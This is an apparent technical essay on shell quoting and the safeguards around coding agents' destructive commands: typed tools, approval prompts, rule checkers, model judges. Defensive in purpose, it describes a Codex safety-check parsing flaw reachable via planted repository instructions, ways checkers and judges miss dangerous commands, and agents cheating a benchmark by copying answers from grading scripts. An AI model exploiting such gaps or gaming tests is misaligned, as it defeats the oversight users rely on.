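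It isn't obvious which program should prevent a forwarding flaw. Poll argues that whoever chooses a very powerful interface is responsible for ensuring that input can't change the meaning of a command. A harness developer who gives a model a full shell has chosen such an interface, but in practice the model does most of the quoting.

### Filtering and escaping

The simplest remedy is to filter out any input that contains special characters, but this also rejects legitimate names. In his lecture notes *Secure Input Handling*, Poll (2024) mentions the Dutch city of 's-Hertogenbosch, whose name begins with an apostrophe. Similarly, a deletion tool that refused spaces could never remove anything named `old notes`. Filters can also miss attacks. Su and Wassermann point out that blocking quotation marks doesn't protect a numeric field, because SQL doesn't put numbers in quotation marks.

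A program that uses escaping accepts such names and marks their special characters as ordinary text. This works only if the programmer knows which interpreter will read the text. PHP, a programming language for websites, had a feature called magic quotes that put a backslash before each quotation mark in incoming data. But the same name might go into a database query, a web page and an email, each of which needs different escaping. When a program put the text straight onto a page, the extra backslashes showed. PHP's developers removed the feature in 2012.

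The agent in the July Cursor deletion made a similar mistake when it escaped quotation marks in a way that PowerShell doesn't recognise. Poll recommends escaping text only when outputting it, because the program then knows where the text is going. An agent therefore has to know which shell the harness uses and, if the command passes through two shells, escape for both in the right order.

### Prepared statements

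Both remedies still put the data inside the command and try to make it harmless there. A prepared statement sends the data separately. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder:

```
SELECT phone FROM members WHERE name = ?
```

The database parses this text and builds the tree, with one empty place for the name. It then puts the value `O'Brien` into that place. Since the database never parses the value, the apostrophe can't end a string. Su and Wassermann's rule holds automatically because the tree is built before the value is added.

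Poll considers this the best defence against SQL injection because it avoids unnecessary parsing. It also limits what an input can make the database do, since a value can no longer add a condition or a second query.

The method works only when the programmer can write the structure in advance. Poll's counterexample is a search page where users build their own queries. A careless programmer can also defeat the method by joining user input to the query text before preparing the query, because the database then parses the input as part of the statement.

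### Argument lists without a shell

For commands, the nearest equivalent is to start the program directly with an argument list:

```
["rm", "-r", "--", "old notes"]
```

No shell reads this list, so nothing splits or expands the name. MITRE rates this approach's effectiveness as high. It is still weaker than a prepared statement, which marks which text is a value, whereas `rm` determines from each string whether it is an option or a name. Adding `--` before the name makes `rm` treat it as a name, but the programmer has to remember to add it, and not every program supports it.

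| Name added to `rm -r` | What happens without protection | Do quotation marks prevent it? | Does an argument list prevent it? | Does `--` prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `old notes` | `rm` receives two names | Yes | Yes | No |
| `R&D` | The shell runs two commands | Yes | Yes | No |
| `~` | `rm` receives the home directory | Yes | Yes | No |
| `-old` | `rm` treats the name as options | No | No | Yes |

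An argument list also loses its benefit if the program it starts is a shell. In `["bash", "-c", "rm -r old notes"]`, the operating system delivers all three strings intact, but Bash then parses the last one as a command. It splits the name `old notes` into two arguments, just as it would if someone had typed the line.

### One string on Windows

Argument lists are less reliable on Windows, where a new process receives a single command line and has to split it into arguments itself, according to the documentation for the Rust programming language. A programmer can still write a list, but a library joins the items into one line, and the arguments arrive intact only if the receiving program splits that line in the same places.

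Some libraries don't try to preserve the divisions between arguments. Microsoft's *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way* tests a standard C function that takes separate arguments and joins them with spaces, without adding quotation marks. When the test passes two arguments, `argument 1` and `argument 2`, the new program receives four. If a correct list contained `old notes` as one argument, the new program would receive `old` and `notes` separately, as in the original accident.

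Most Windows programs split the command line by a shared convention, and Microsoft provides a function that quotes any argument so that these programs can recover it exactly. The function puts quotation marks around arguments with spaces and adds backslashes where the convention requires them. But cmd.exe doesn't follow the convention and treats every quotation mark as the start or end of a quoted section, even if a backslash precedes it. Text for cmd.exe therefore needs a second round of escaping with the caret, which is cmd.exe's own escape character.

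In April 2024, Rust's developers disclosed a serious flaw in how its standard library handled this difference. Albini (2024) explains in *CVE-2024-24576* that they had promised the library would pass arguments to a new program unchanged, without a shell evaluating them. But Windows runs batch files, which are scripts of Command Prompt commands, through the cmd.exe shell. Rust's special escaping for this case was incomplete, so an attacker who controlled an argument could run other commands even if the programmer had correctly used an argument list.

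The developers could not find a way to escape every argument correctly for cmd.exe, so in version 1.77.2 they improved the escaping and made the library return an error when it couldn't escape an argument safely. A harness could likewise refuse to run a command that it can't pass on faithfully. The agent would then get an error it could respond to, and the files would be intact.

This fix still had a gap because the library applied the special escaping only if the file name ended in `.bat` or `.cmd`. Windows ignores spaces and full stops at the end of a file name, so a name with these added could fail the check and still run as a batch file. Again, two programs interpreted the same text differently, this time the file name. Albini (2024), in *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)*, rates the remaining risk as low because it arises only in unusual conditions. Version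 1.81.0 closed the gap in September 2024.

### A folder called "New folder"

Ordinary work can reveal a flaw that researchers would normally find by attacking a system. *Shift Happens* (Gascou, 2026) describes one in the Windows right-click menu. While working with PowerShell scripts on an up-to-date Windows 11 laptop, Gascou chose "Open PowerShell window here" and got an error message. Gascou reproduced the error on a test version of Windows 11 with a folder called "New folder", the default name for new folders.

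Windows builds the command for this menu entry by inserting the folder's path into a template. The template put double quotation marks around the path, but PowerShell's startup code removed them when it split the command line, and PowerShell then parsed the remaining text again as a command. This second parse treated the space in "New folder" as a separator between two arguments. An ordinary name caused only an error, but the same fault let an attacker run commands through a malicious folder name.

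Earlier versions had single quotation marks in the template. These were still there after the first parse, but Windows allows apostrophes in folder names, so a name could still end the quoted text early. Gascou dates this flaw to April 2017, when the menu entry appeared. Microsoft decided that the findings did not require an immediate security update and fixed the problem in a test version a month later. Starting PowerShell with the folder as its working directory also keeps the path out of the command text, so nothing parses it as part of a command.

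Gascou also asked several language models to write a script that adds such a menu entry. All of them produced the flawed command with single quotation marks, and none warned about it. The only model Gascou names is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so current models may do better. But Microsoft itself used the flawed template for years, and a model that learned it from published scripts may repeat the old mistake in new ones.

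### The git arguments in Codex

The other 2026 case involves the safety check that Codex, an AI agent, uses to decide which commands it can run without asking the user. According to OpenAI (2026), this check interpreted one PowerShell marker differently from PowerShell itself. The marker tells PowerShell to stop applying its usual parsing rules to the rest of the line. Codex could therefore mistake a git command that writes a file for a safe one and run it without approval.

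An attacker could exploit this only if a user opened a repository the attacker had prepared and Codex followed the instructions in it. The command could then change Codex's settings, if the file system protections allowed the write, and Codex might later run the attacker's program. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.131.0 of the command-line program. OpenAI says the flaw did not turn off the sandbox, which on macOS and Linux can by default block writes outside the permitted folders.

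Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) places the fault in the handling of arguments to git commands. The two descriptions are consistent, since the arguments determine whether a git command only reads or also writes. In Poll's terms, this was a processing flaw, because the safety check parsed PowerShell incorrectly. But the check had to parse PowerShell only because the model's command was text that PowerShell would parse later.

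### An agent writes the whole command

The comparison with command injection has a serious weakness. Su and Wassermann assume that the constant parts of a query represent the programmer's intentions, so their definition doesn't count it as injection when a programmer mistakenly writes a query that deletes a needed table. An agent usually writes the entire command, so there is no constant part that someone else has approved.

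The definition then cannot separate injections from legitimate commands. If the whole command counts as constant, no command can be an injection, and if it counts as inserted text, the rule has to permit complete commands, including `rm -r old notes`. Su and Wassermann also describe a web application as more than an interface for arbitrary interaction with a database, whereas a shell tool is meant to give an agent that kind of interaction with the computer. A website loses little by using prepared statements because it never needed the freedom they remove, but an agent without a general command tool can do much less.

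Some of the theory does apply to agents. The agent in the first example meant the folder name, which probably came from the user's request or a listing, as one unit. This is the same boundary between data and command, but it exists only in the agent's intention. SQLCHECK could follow a user's text because it marked both ends, whereas a model's output has no marks to show which words came from a file name. A harness could recover some of these boundaries by comparing a command with the names in earlier listings, but it would miss names that the model shortened or reproduced incorrectly.

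The theory applies fully when an agent writes a script that handles many files. The agent is the programmer, the script is the template, and the file names are data that the agent may never have seen. The command that deleted the Mythic Society's records worked this way. It used `$1` as a placeholder for each folder's name, which is the shell's closest equivalent to a prepared statement, but the quoting error changed the template before any name was passed to it.

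Security practice also relies on programmers solving the problem once. A programmer writes a query, someone reviews it, and a tested library handles every value that users enter. An agent that composes a new command for each task has to get the quoting right every time, usually without review. For a routine job such as deleting a folder, the harness developer can write the fixed part of the command in advance and let the model supply only the folder's name.

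## What structured tool calls prevent and what they leave open

How much a structured tool call protects the user depends on what its fields contain. If a delete tool takes only a folder's path, the model can't make a shell quoting mistake. A tool that runs shell commands also receives a structured message, but one field holds a complete command, so the harness can parse the message correctly and still run a command that deletes the wrong folder.

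### How a model writes a tool call

OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the harness sends the model a list of tools along with the prompt. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which specifies the fields, types and permitted values of a call in a form that software can check. The schema for a delete tool might require one text field called `path` and forbid any others.

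A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing in this process guarantees valid JSON. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the usual faults, including JSON that doesn't parse, missing fields and values of the wrong type. A harness can check the finished call against the schema and return an error, but the model then has to generate the call again.

Constrained decoding prevents these faults as the model writes the call. The provider converts the schema into a grammar, and at each step the model can choose only tokens that keep the call valid. If a field requires a whole number, for example, the model can't start the value with a quotation mark. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this as "strict" mode, and OpenAI recommends always using it.

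A tool call can match its schema and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs the number of passengers. According to Anthropic, the model might write `"two"` without strict mode, but with strict mode the call always contains `2`. But the schema guarantees only a whole number, so `3` would also pass. Similarly, a schema that only requires a path to be text accepts `/`, the root directory.

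Better schemas can rule out some wrong calls. OpenAI's example of a bad design is a light switch with separate `on` and `off` fields, because a model could set both to true. OpenAI also advises developers not to ask the model for values their code already has. If the harness creates a temporary folder and stores its path, the tool that removes the folder needs no arguments, so the model cannot supply the wrong path.

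### JSON's own escaping

Because JSON uses the backslash for escaping, a Windows path needs two backslashes for each one. The examples that iceweasel-oai gives to models in Codex follow this rule and write a folder as `C:\\myrepo`. Here is what happens to three versions of a path:

| What the model writes | What the harness receives |
|---|---|
| `"D:\\temp\\notes"` | `D:\temp\notes` |
| `"D:\temp\notes"` | `D:`, a tab, `emp`, a line break, `otes` |
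| `"D:\old"` | An error, because `\o` means nothing in JSON |

The second version is valid JSON and satisfies a schema that requires text, so strict mode would allow it. A deletion with this path would fail harmlessly, since Windows file names can't contain tabs or line breaks. If the agent makes the same mistake in a script it saves to a file, the mistake may change the script without causing an error.

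Code contains many quotation marks and line breaks, which must be escaped in JSON. Microsoft (2025) contrasts a database query wrapped in JSON, with a backslash before each inner quotation mark, with a call that sends the query as plain text. OpenAI supports plain-text calls through custom tools, partly to avoid unnecessary JSON. Microsoft lists better usability and readability as benefits of the feature in GPT-5.

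Sending a command as plain text instead of JSON removes one layer of escaping, but the shell still parses the command the same way. `rm -r old notes` deletes the wrong folder in either format.

A developer can also define a grammar for a custom tool, and constrained decoding then makes the model's text follow it. The forum post *Responses API Patches function* reproduces the grammar of a tool that OpenAI's models use to edit files. To delete a file, the model writes a line with `*** Delete File:` followed by the file's name. The name ends only at a line break, so spaces and quotation marks in it need no escaping.

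### One deletion through four interfaces

Suppose again that the agent wants to delete `/home/ana/project/old notes` and keep the folder `notes` next to it. Four kinds of tool could receive the request:

```
Shell string           {"command": "rm -r \"old notes\""}
Wrapped shell string   {"command": ["bash", "-c", "rm -r \"old notes\""]}
Argument list          {"command": ["rm", "-r", "--", "old notes"]}
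Typed delete           {"path": "/home/ana/project/old notes"}
```

The wrapped shell string looks like an argument list but protects no better than the plain string, since Bash still parses its last item. One of Codex's Windows tools has a description, quoted by iceweasel-oai, under which the model should begin most commands with `["powershell.exe", "-Command"]`, so the next item is a complete line of PowerShell. Another Codex tool, `shell_command`, takes the same line as a single string. According to OpenAI, Codex treats every command internally as an argument list, but some tools wrap several shell commands in one invocation. A harness that checks only the first item of such a list can identify which shell will run but not what it will delete.

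Passing a command as a true argument list avoids the shell, but `rm` still parses the items for options, and a relative path still depends on the working directory.

With a typed delete tool, the choice of tool determines the action, and the only field holds a literal absolute path. "Literal" means that every character is part of the name, so a path ending in `/~` refers to a folder called `~`. This protection depends on the code behind the tool, which should pass the path directly to the operating system's file functions. If the developer instead inserts the path into an `rm -r` command and sends it to Bash, the call again has all the faults of a shell string, and they are hidden from the model.

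| What can go wrong | Shell string | Wrapped shell string | Argument list | Typed delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A space splits the name | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A tilde, wildcard or variable expands | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two programs read quotation marks differently | Yes | Yes | On Windows | No |
| The program takes the name for an option | Yes | Yes | Without `--` | No |
| A relative path starts from the wrong folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
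| A link leads to another folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unless the tool checks |
| The agent chooses the wrong folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using an absolute path would also protect the other interfaces from a wrong working directory, but a typed tool can require an absolute path and reject anything else.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* includes a typed delete. The tool lets Claude keep notes between conversations in a folder called `/memories`, and the developer writes the code that carries out each operation. Anthropic tells developers to reject requests to delete `/memories` itself, and to resolve every path to its final location and check that it is still inside the folder. OpenClaw's *apply patch*, a tool for editing and deleting files, likewise limits paths to the agent's workspace unless the developer turns this off.

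Even typed operations can be ambiguous. The memory tool's `delete` removes a single file if the path names a file, and everything inside if it names a folder. An agent that mistakes a folder for a file will delete more than it expects. OpenAI's patch tool avoids this ambiguity with a `delete_file` operation that removes a single file.

The memory tool's `create` operation has a similar problem. Claude is told that it "creates or overwrites" a file, but Anthropic's reference version returns an error if the file exists. Anthropic lets developers choose either behaviour, so the same call can fail harmlessly in one application and replace a file in another. The `rename` operation, by contrast, must return an error if the destination exists, which prevents the kind of overwriting to which Gupta attributes the Gemini CLI losses.

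Some apparent safeguards in a schema add little. Glama's *delete memory* lists a tool for deleting an agent's stored notes. According to its description, one field must contain an absolute path without `~` or `..`. This is good advice, but a description alone doesn't enforce it. Another field, `confirm`, must be true before the tool deletes anything. The model fills in that field itself and may routinely set it to true, so the call doesn't show that any person agreed.

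### A small test of schemas

Schemas could also help a model choose better actions, for instance by making clearer what each tool does. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested this with three ways of presenting the same tools:

- a description in ordinary prose
- a JSON schema
- the same schema with detailed error messages that identify the faulty field

Sigdel and Baral generated the prose and the schemas for each tool from one specification, so all versions contained the same information. The model had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system by searching logs, reading files and running tests, with a budget of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. They used eight tasks and repeated each combination three times, which gave 276 runs after they excluded 12 that timed out.

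| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not suit the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by almost a third, but unsuitable calls more than tripled. Only a valid call could count as unsuitable, so a model that wrote more valid calls had more chances to make that mistake, and the increase doesn't mean that schemas made its choices worse. Failures totaled about 6.9 per run with prose and 6.8 with schemas, while the average budget was 7 steps. Nearly every step seems to have gone wrong in all three conditions, and schemas mostly changed the type of failure.

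The study supports very little beyond this. Its only model was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny compared with the models that run coding agents. The model never solved a task, so the study can't show whether schemas improve success. The detailed error messages didn't change any of the averages, and none of the tasks measured destructive actions. The results do fit the booking example, in that a schema can make a call valid without making it appropriate.

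### The evidence for the shell

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran a much larger comparison with two capable models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They gave the models five interfaces:

- **Typed tools:** a fixed set of tools, which the model calls one at a time.
- **Typed tools and Bash:** the same set plus a shell.
- **Bash:** a shell only.
- **Bash with saved tools:** a shell and a permanent folder where the agent can store scripts for later tasks.
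- **Programs over typed tools:** the model writes short Python programs that can call the typed tools in loops and sequences but have no other way to act.

The first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company with shared services and 17 artificial coworkers. The second, APEX-Agents, consists of professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved completely, with Opus 4.8 before GPT-5.5:

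| Interface | TheAgentCompany (174 tasks) | APEX-Agents (480 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 24.1% / 25.3% | 24.2% / 23.3% |
| Typed tools and Bash | 50.0% / 47.7% | 29.8% / 29.6% |
| Bash | 50.6% / 47.7% | 30.0% / 28.3% |
| Bash with saved tools | 47.7% / 45.4% | 28.3% / 29.2% |
| Programs over typed tools | 29.9% / 24.1% | 22.3% / 20.6% |

Bash also cost less than typed tools for both models on both benchmarks. The largest saving was for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, where typed tools cost $1.20 per task and Bash cost $0.37.

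Mak and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs by cause. On APEX-Agents, the causes were much the same for every interface. Agents left out requirements, misapplied professional rules or produced wrong figures and formats. On TheAgentCompany, the causes depended more on the interface. Agents with typed tools mostly delivered incomplete work or had trouble reaching a service or file. Agents with a shell most often declared a task complete without checking it. Agents that wrote programs to call typed tools had the highest share of cut-off final messages, and only 65% of their calls succeeded, compared with more than 90% for the other interfaces.

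The comparison measures more than the effect of format, because the interfaces also differed in what they allowed. Mak and colleagues had to write the typed tools for TheAgentCompany themselves. Six of the 60 tools worked on local files, and these could read, list and write files but not run a program. An agent with only typed tools therefore couldn't run the tests for code it had written. The gap between Bash and typed tools was widest in software engineering, where running code matters most, and the interface made the least difference in corporate law. A fuller set of typed tools might have done better.

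The study measured task scores and cost, which show what developers may lose by removing the shell. It didn't measure accidental deletion, so its results don't show that the shell is safe.

### The case for and against the shell

The best argument for the shell is that one line can replace many tool calls. When agents had only Bash on TheAgentCompany, 94% of their calls joined commands or used constructs such as loops, and a typical call contained four commands. Models also know the shell well. Mak and colleagues describe Bash as a native language of action that developers train leading models to use, whereas a model has to learn a new typed tool from its description.

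The shell also gives the agent access to everything on the machine, including programs the harness developer never considered. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant that finds, sorts and renames a user's files. A fixed list of actions would be safer than a shell, but developers would have to foresee every action, and the assistant would lose most of its ability to handle loosely worded searches.

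Anthropic has moved parts of Claude Code towards the shell. On macOS and Linux, the agent no longer has separate search tools by default and instead runs `find` and `grep` through Bash. The remaining typed tools also rely on the shell for cases they don't cover. For example, the edit tool does not change files that use an old text encoding, and returns instructions for the model to use a suitable shell command or ask the user.

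Full shell access also makes accidents worse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an assistant with such access might accidentally delete many files even when nobody is attacking it. Joining commands in one call adds to the risk, because a typical call contains four and all of them may have run before the agent sees any output.

Broad access can also lead agents to act in ways their developers didn't intend. Mak and colleagues found that some agents with a shell cheated by copying answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, while others read the files behind the artificial coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the reported runs. The cheating wasn't destructive, but it shows how hard it is to predict what agents can do with a shell.

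Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where developers can isolate it, and programs that call typed tools where an organisation's rules require a fixed set of actions. Their results also support combining the shell with typed tools. Adding typed tools to Bash changed the average score on TheAgentCompany by −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +1.9), so any loss was probably small. The agents also made about half as many shell calls, which suggests that models will use typed tools when available. The combination cost more than Bash alone, but the result gives little reason to fear that a typed delete tool would make an agent less capable.

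A structured deletion tool protects files only if the agent uses it. At Zup, Pinto and colleagues found that blocking direct file deletion achieved nothing while an unrestricted shell could delete the same files. In the June Cursor case, the agent had a separate tool for deleting files, which the user had just approved. It still removed the folder with `rmdir`, which ran automatically. A tool that handles files but not folders may encourage agents to use the shell, since they then have no other way to delete a folder. The harness therefore needs a typed operation that can complete a routine deletion, and a rule against doing the same deletion through the shell.

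### Narrow tools for editing and reading

Developers have already built similar protection into editing tools. Pinto and colleagues write that models often cut off or omit text when they rewrite a long file. Zup's edit tool therefore takes the file's name, the old text and the new text, and replaces only the old text. The team reports that refining its tools' descriptions, fields and error messages improved the agent's reliability more than adjusting prompts did, but gives no measurements.

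Claude Code's edit tool also requires the text being replaced to match the file exactly. That text must appear only once, unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence. If the agent misremembers the passage, the edit fails and the file stays unchanged.

Claude Code's `Write` tool can replace a whole file, and its calls include no old text to compare with the file's contents. Anthropic's main protection is to require the model to read an existing file before overwriting it. This rule still applies to Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models, but newer ones can usually overwrite a file they haven't read in the session, as long as reading it wouldn't need the user's permission. Zup's agent has a similar rule for edits, but it is only an instruction in the prompt, so it works only if the model follows it.

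Separate tools for reading and changing files also make it easier for the harness to decide when to ask the user for consent. In Zup's approval mode, the agent can read files without consent but needs it for every edit and shell command, and the harness can identify which rule applies from the tool's name. If a single shell tool does everything, the harness has to work out from the text of each command whether it reads or deletes files.

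Rules also have to cover every tool that can do the same thing. On Windows, Claude Code can have both a Bash tool and a PowerShell tool, and a rule for one doesn't restrict the other. So if a user forbids a command in Bash, Claude Code turns off the PowerShell tool for that session by default, so that Claude can't run the command there instead.

### Labels for destructive tools

Many agents get additional tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which separate programs, called servers, offer tools to an agent's harness. Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach labels that describe how each tool behaves. The project's maintainers, in a review by Model Context Protocol (2026), explain four of them:

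| Label | What it tells the harness | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

The default values are cautious, so a harness should treat a tool without labels as possibly destructive. Many servers provide no labels, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Harnesses most often use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if the server has also labelled it read-only.

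The labels are only hints, which the protocol does not enforce. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, whether through a programming mistake or on purpose. Under the standard, harnesses should therefore not trust labels unless they trust the server. During the original review, contributor Basil Hosmer argued that harnesses should ignore labels from untrusted servers altogether. For a firm guarantee, the maintainers recommend controls outside the tool, such as a sandbox.

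A label also applies to a whole tool rather than to a particular call. A shell tool can destroy data, so it needs the destructive label even when the agent only uses it to list a folder. A harness that follows the label will ask for confirmation before every call, and users may stop reading the requests. For a typed delete tool, the label is accurate on every call, but it doesn't show whether the path is the one the user meant.

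## Checks before a command runs and limits on the damage

Agents will probably keep a shell for work that typed tools don't cover, so developers also put safeguards around commands. Approval prompts and automatic checks act before a command starts, a sandbox limits it while it runs, and undo tools help afterwards. A check beforehand can prevent all of the damage, but it requires predicting what the command will do from its text.

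### What a person can see in a prompt

In the simplest approval check, the harness shows each command to the user and waits for consent. Claude Code's approval prompt contains a short description and the text of the command, such as "Run the test suite" and `npm test` in Anthropic's example.

An approval prompt can stop a wrong argument or a bad plan if the fault is visible in the command's text. A careful user who knows the shell would probably refuse `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. But the text doesn't show that a target will change during parsing, as in the Cursor deletions, or what is on the disk, such as whether the destination folder of a `move` exists.

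Frequent prompts also wear down attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same article gives better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

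Careful users may do better than the testers, because the testers had none of their own files at stake and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces prompts. But the danger in the test was plain in the text, and a quoting mistake that leaves the intended path on the screen should be harder to catch.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all approval prompts. After the June deletion in Cursor, staff advised the user to approve every command. Someone replying in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* objected that people would soon approve commands out of habit. Cursor staff agreed and favoured asking only about recursive or forced deletions, especially if the resolved target is a drive root, the home folder or anything above the workspace.

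A useful prompt would therefore be rare and would show the resolved target. For the unquoted command from the first example, it might look like this:

```
rm -r old notes

Will permanently delete:
  /home/ana/project/old      does not exist
  /home/ana/project/notes    folder, 212 files, last changed today
```

A user who knows nothing about quotation marks could spot the mistake in a list of the files to be deleted. The harness can produce that list only if it resolves the names exactly as the shell and `rm` will. It may not be able to if the command passes through a second shell or depends on another program's output, in which case the prompt should show the target as unknown.

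### Rules about commands and targets

The simplest automatic checks compare the command with a list of patterns. They are fast and predictable, but they miss any command the list's author didn't think of. For example, Cursor's deletion protection often misses `rmdir`.

Claude Code checks a command's target as well as the command itself. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists "critical paths", which include the root, every folder directly under it, the user's home directory, Windows drive roots, and the working directory and its parents. If `rm` or `rmdir` targets one of these, the user's rules cannot approve the command in advance, and Claude Code asks for consent even in the mode that skips almost all other prompts.

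The list extends the root protection in `rm` and covers several of the earlier accidents, including `rm -rf ~`. It also covers a wildcard directly after a variable, as in `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, so it catches the kind of mistake in Steam's script whether or not the variable is empty.

Claude Code applies stricter rules to PowerShell's `Remove-Item`. Without asking the user, it refuses to run the command on a system path, the home directory, or any target that ends in a wildcard such as `\*`. The wildcard rule also blocks legitimate commands, such as one that empties a build folder, so the agent has to name the items to remove.

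Rules of this kind catch tildes, variables and wildcards that expand to cover a huge number of files, but they don't protect ordinary folders. For example, `rm -r old notes` would still delete the current notes, because the shell treats `old` and `notes` as separate names and neither is on the list.

A checker has to look at the disk to judge commands whose effect depends on the disk's state. Claude Code does this in one case, when a command such as `git reset --hard` would discard uncommitted work. It first runs `git status` and passes the result to a model that judges the command.

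### Scoring a command with CARE

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combine rules, a parser and a model judge in one checker for Bash commands. CARE never runs the command during the check. It works in three stages:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, for example by removing an outer call to another shell and simplifying the quoting.
2. It parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. They cover what the command does, which paths it touches, whether it matches any of 139 known risky patterns, and whether its structure is suspicious.
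3. It adds up the scores and allows the command, blocks it or marks it as borderline.

The sum is weighted:

*score = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure*

CARE allows a command if its total score is below 0.15 and blocks it if the score is 0.35 or higher. Scores in between are borderline. For example, a command that scores 0.6 for its action and zero for everything else has a total of 0.18. CARE blocks a borderline command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected path, and otherwise sends it to a language model.

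CARE's path score depends on both the location and the action. CARE expands the home directory, follows symbolic links up to a limit, and treats reading a system file as much less risky than writing to it. When Liu and colleagues removed path scoring from a version of CARE without the model, the share of dangerous commands that version caught fell from 75.91% to 52.73%.

The main test had 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. CARE blocked 75.91% of the dangerous commands and 0.91% (three) of the safe ones. It called the language model for only 23 of the 549 commands, so the average check took 2.32 milliseconds. When the same model judged every command without CARE, it caught 67.27% of the dangerous commands and blocked 11.25% of the safe ones. A list of 22 text patterns caught only 17.27% of the dangerous commands but raised no false alarms.

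CARE raised more false alarms on three other samples of harmless commands, blocking between 8% and 13% of them. Part of the increase may be because Liu and colleagues deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous, such as ones that delete temporary files, in the pool for these samples. These samples are probably the better guide to how often CARE would raise false alarms for an agent that tidies folders.

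A stricter threshold would catch more dangerous commands but interrupt far more work. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version without the model raised detection to 96.82% and false alarms to 23.10%. Even at the normal setting, most blocks are unnecessary when dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE stops about 76 of the 100, misses 24 and blocks about 90 harmless commands.

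These results are weak evidence about accidents, because most of the dangerous commands came from collections of attacks. CARE also checks one command at a time, without access to the user's request, so it can detect that deleting the home directory is dangerous but not that `notes` is the wrong folder.

### Judges that know what the user asked for

A second model can compare the agent's command with the user's request. In Claude Code's auto mode, such a model reviews most actions outside the project and most shell commands. The user sees a prompt only if the reviewing model keeps blocking the agent or a rule requires a prompt. Auto mode has been the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026.

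Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that works in two steps. The judge first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because a persuasive one could mislead the judge, and withholds tool output because it might contain planted instructions.

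The judge has access to the user's request, so it can catch vague requests and bad plans, which rules about paths miss. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The command was clear, but the user may have meant only local branches, so auto mode should block it.

The judge might also detect missing quotation marks. If the user asked the agent to delete "old notes" and the agent writes `rm -r old notes`, the judge can compare the command with the request. But if the agent found the folder's name in a listing, the judge has nothing to compare the command with, because it never receives that listing.

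Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, but the sample is small, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic has since changed the model behind the judge. In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

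Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse than prompts for someone who reviews every action carefully, but it is very likely an improvement for someone who approves almost everything.

Adding a model judge to a set of rules can let more harmful commands through. Liu and colleagues had a model write 600 commands from harmful instructions and ran them in a container. Without checks, 74.83% succeeded. With CARE's rules alone, 37.33% did. Adding the model judge raised the figure to 52.50% because it approved commands that the rules had flagged. The judge was the same model that had written the commands, which may have made it more likely to approve them.

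### Running the form that was checked

Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, found that approval checks in production agents can interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it. A better parser in the checker would narrow this gap, but the checker and the shell would still interpret each command separately, and shell text is hard to interpret before it runs.

Li's remedy is to interpret a command's text only once. A program called ShellPlan turns the command into a structured plan that lists the programs to run and their arguments, then checks the plan against the user's rules. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the programs itself and never gives the original text to a shell. It accepts only part of the Bash language and refuses anything else or refers it to the user.

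This removes the parser differential between the checker and the shell but not the one between the agent and the shell. The plan for `rm -r old notes` would still contain two names, but a prompt built from the plan would show both names as `rm` receives them.

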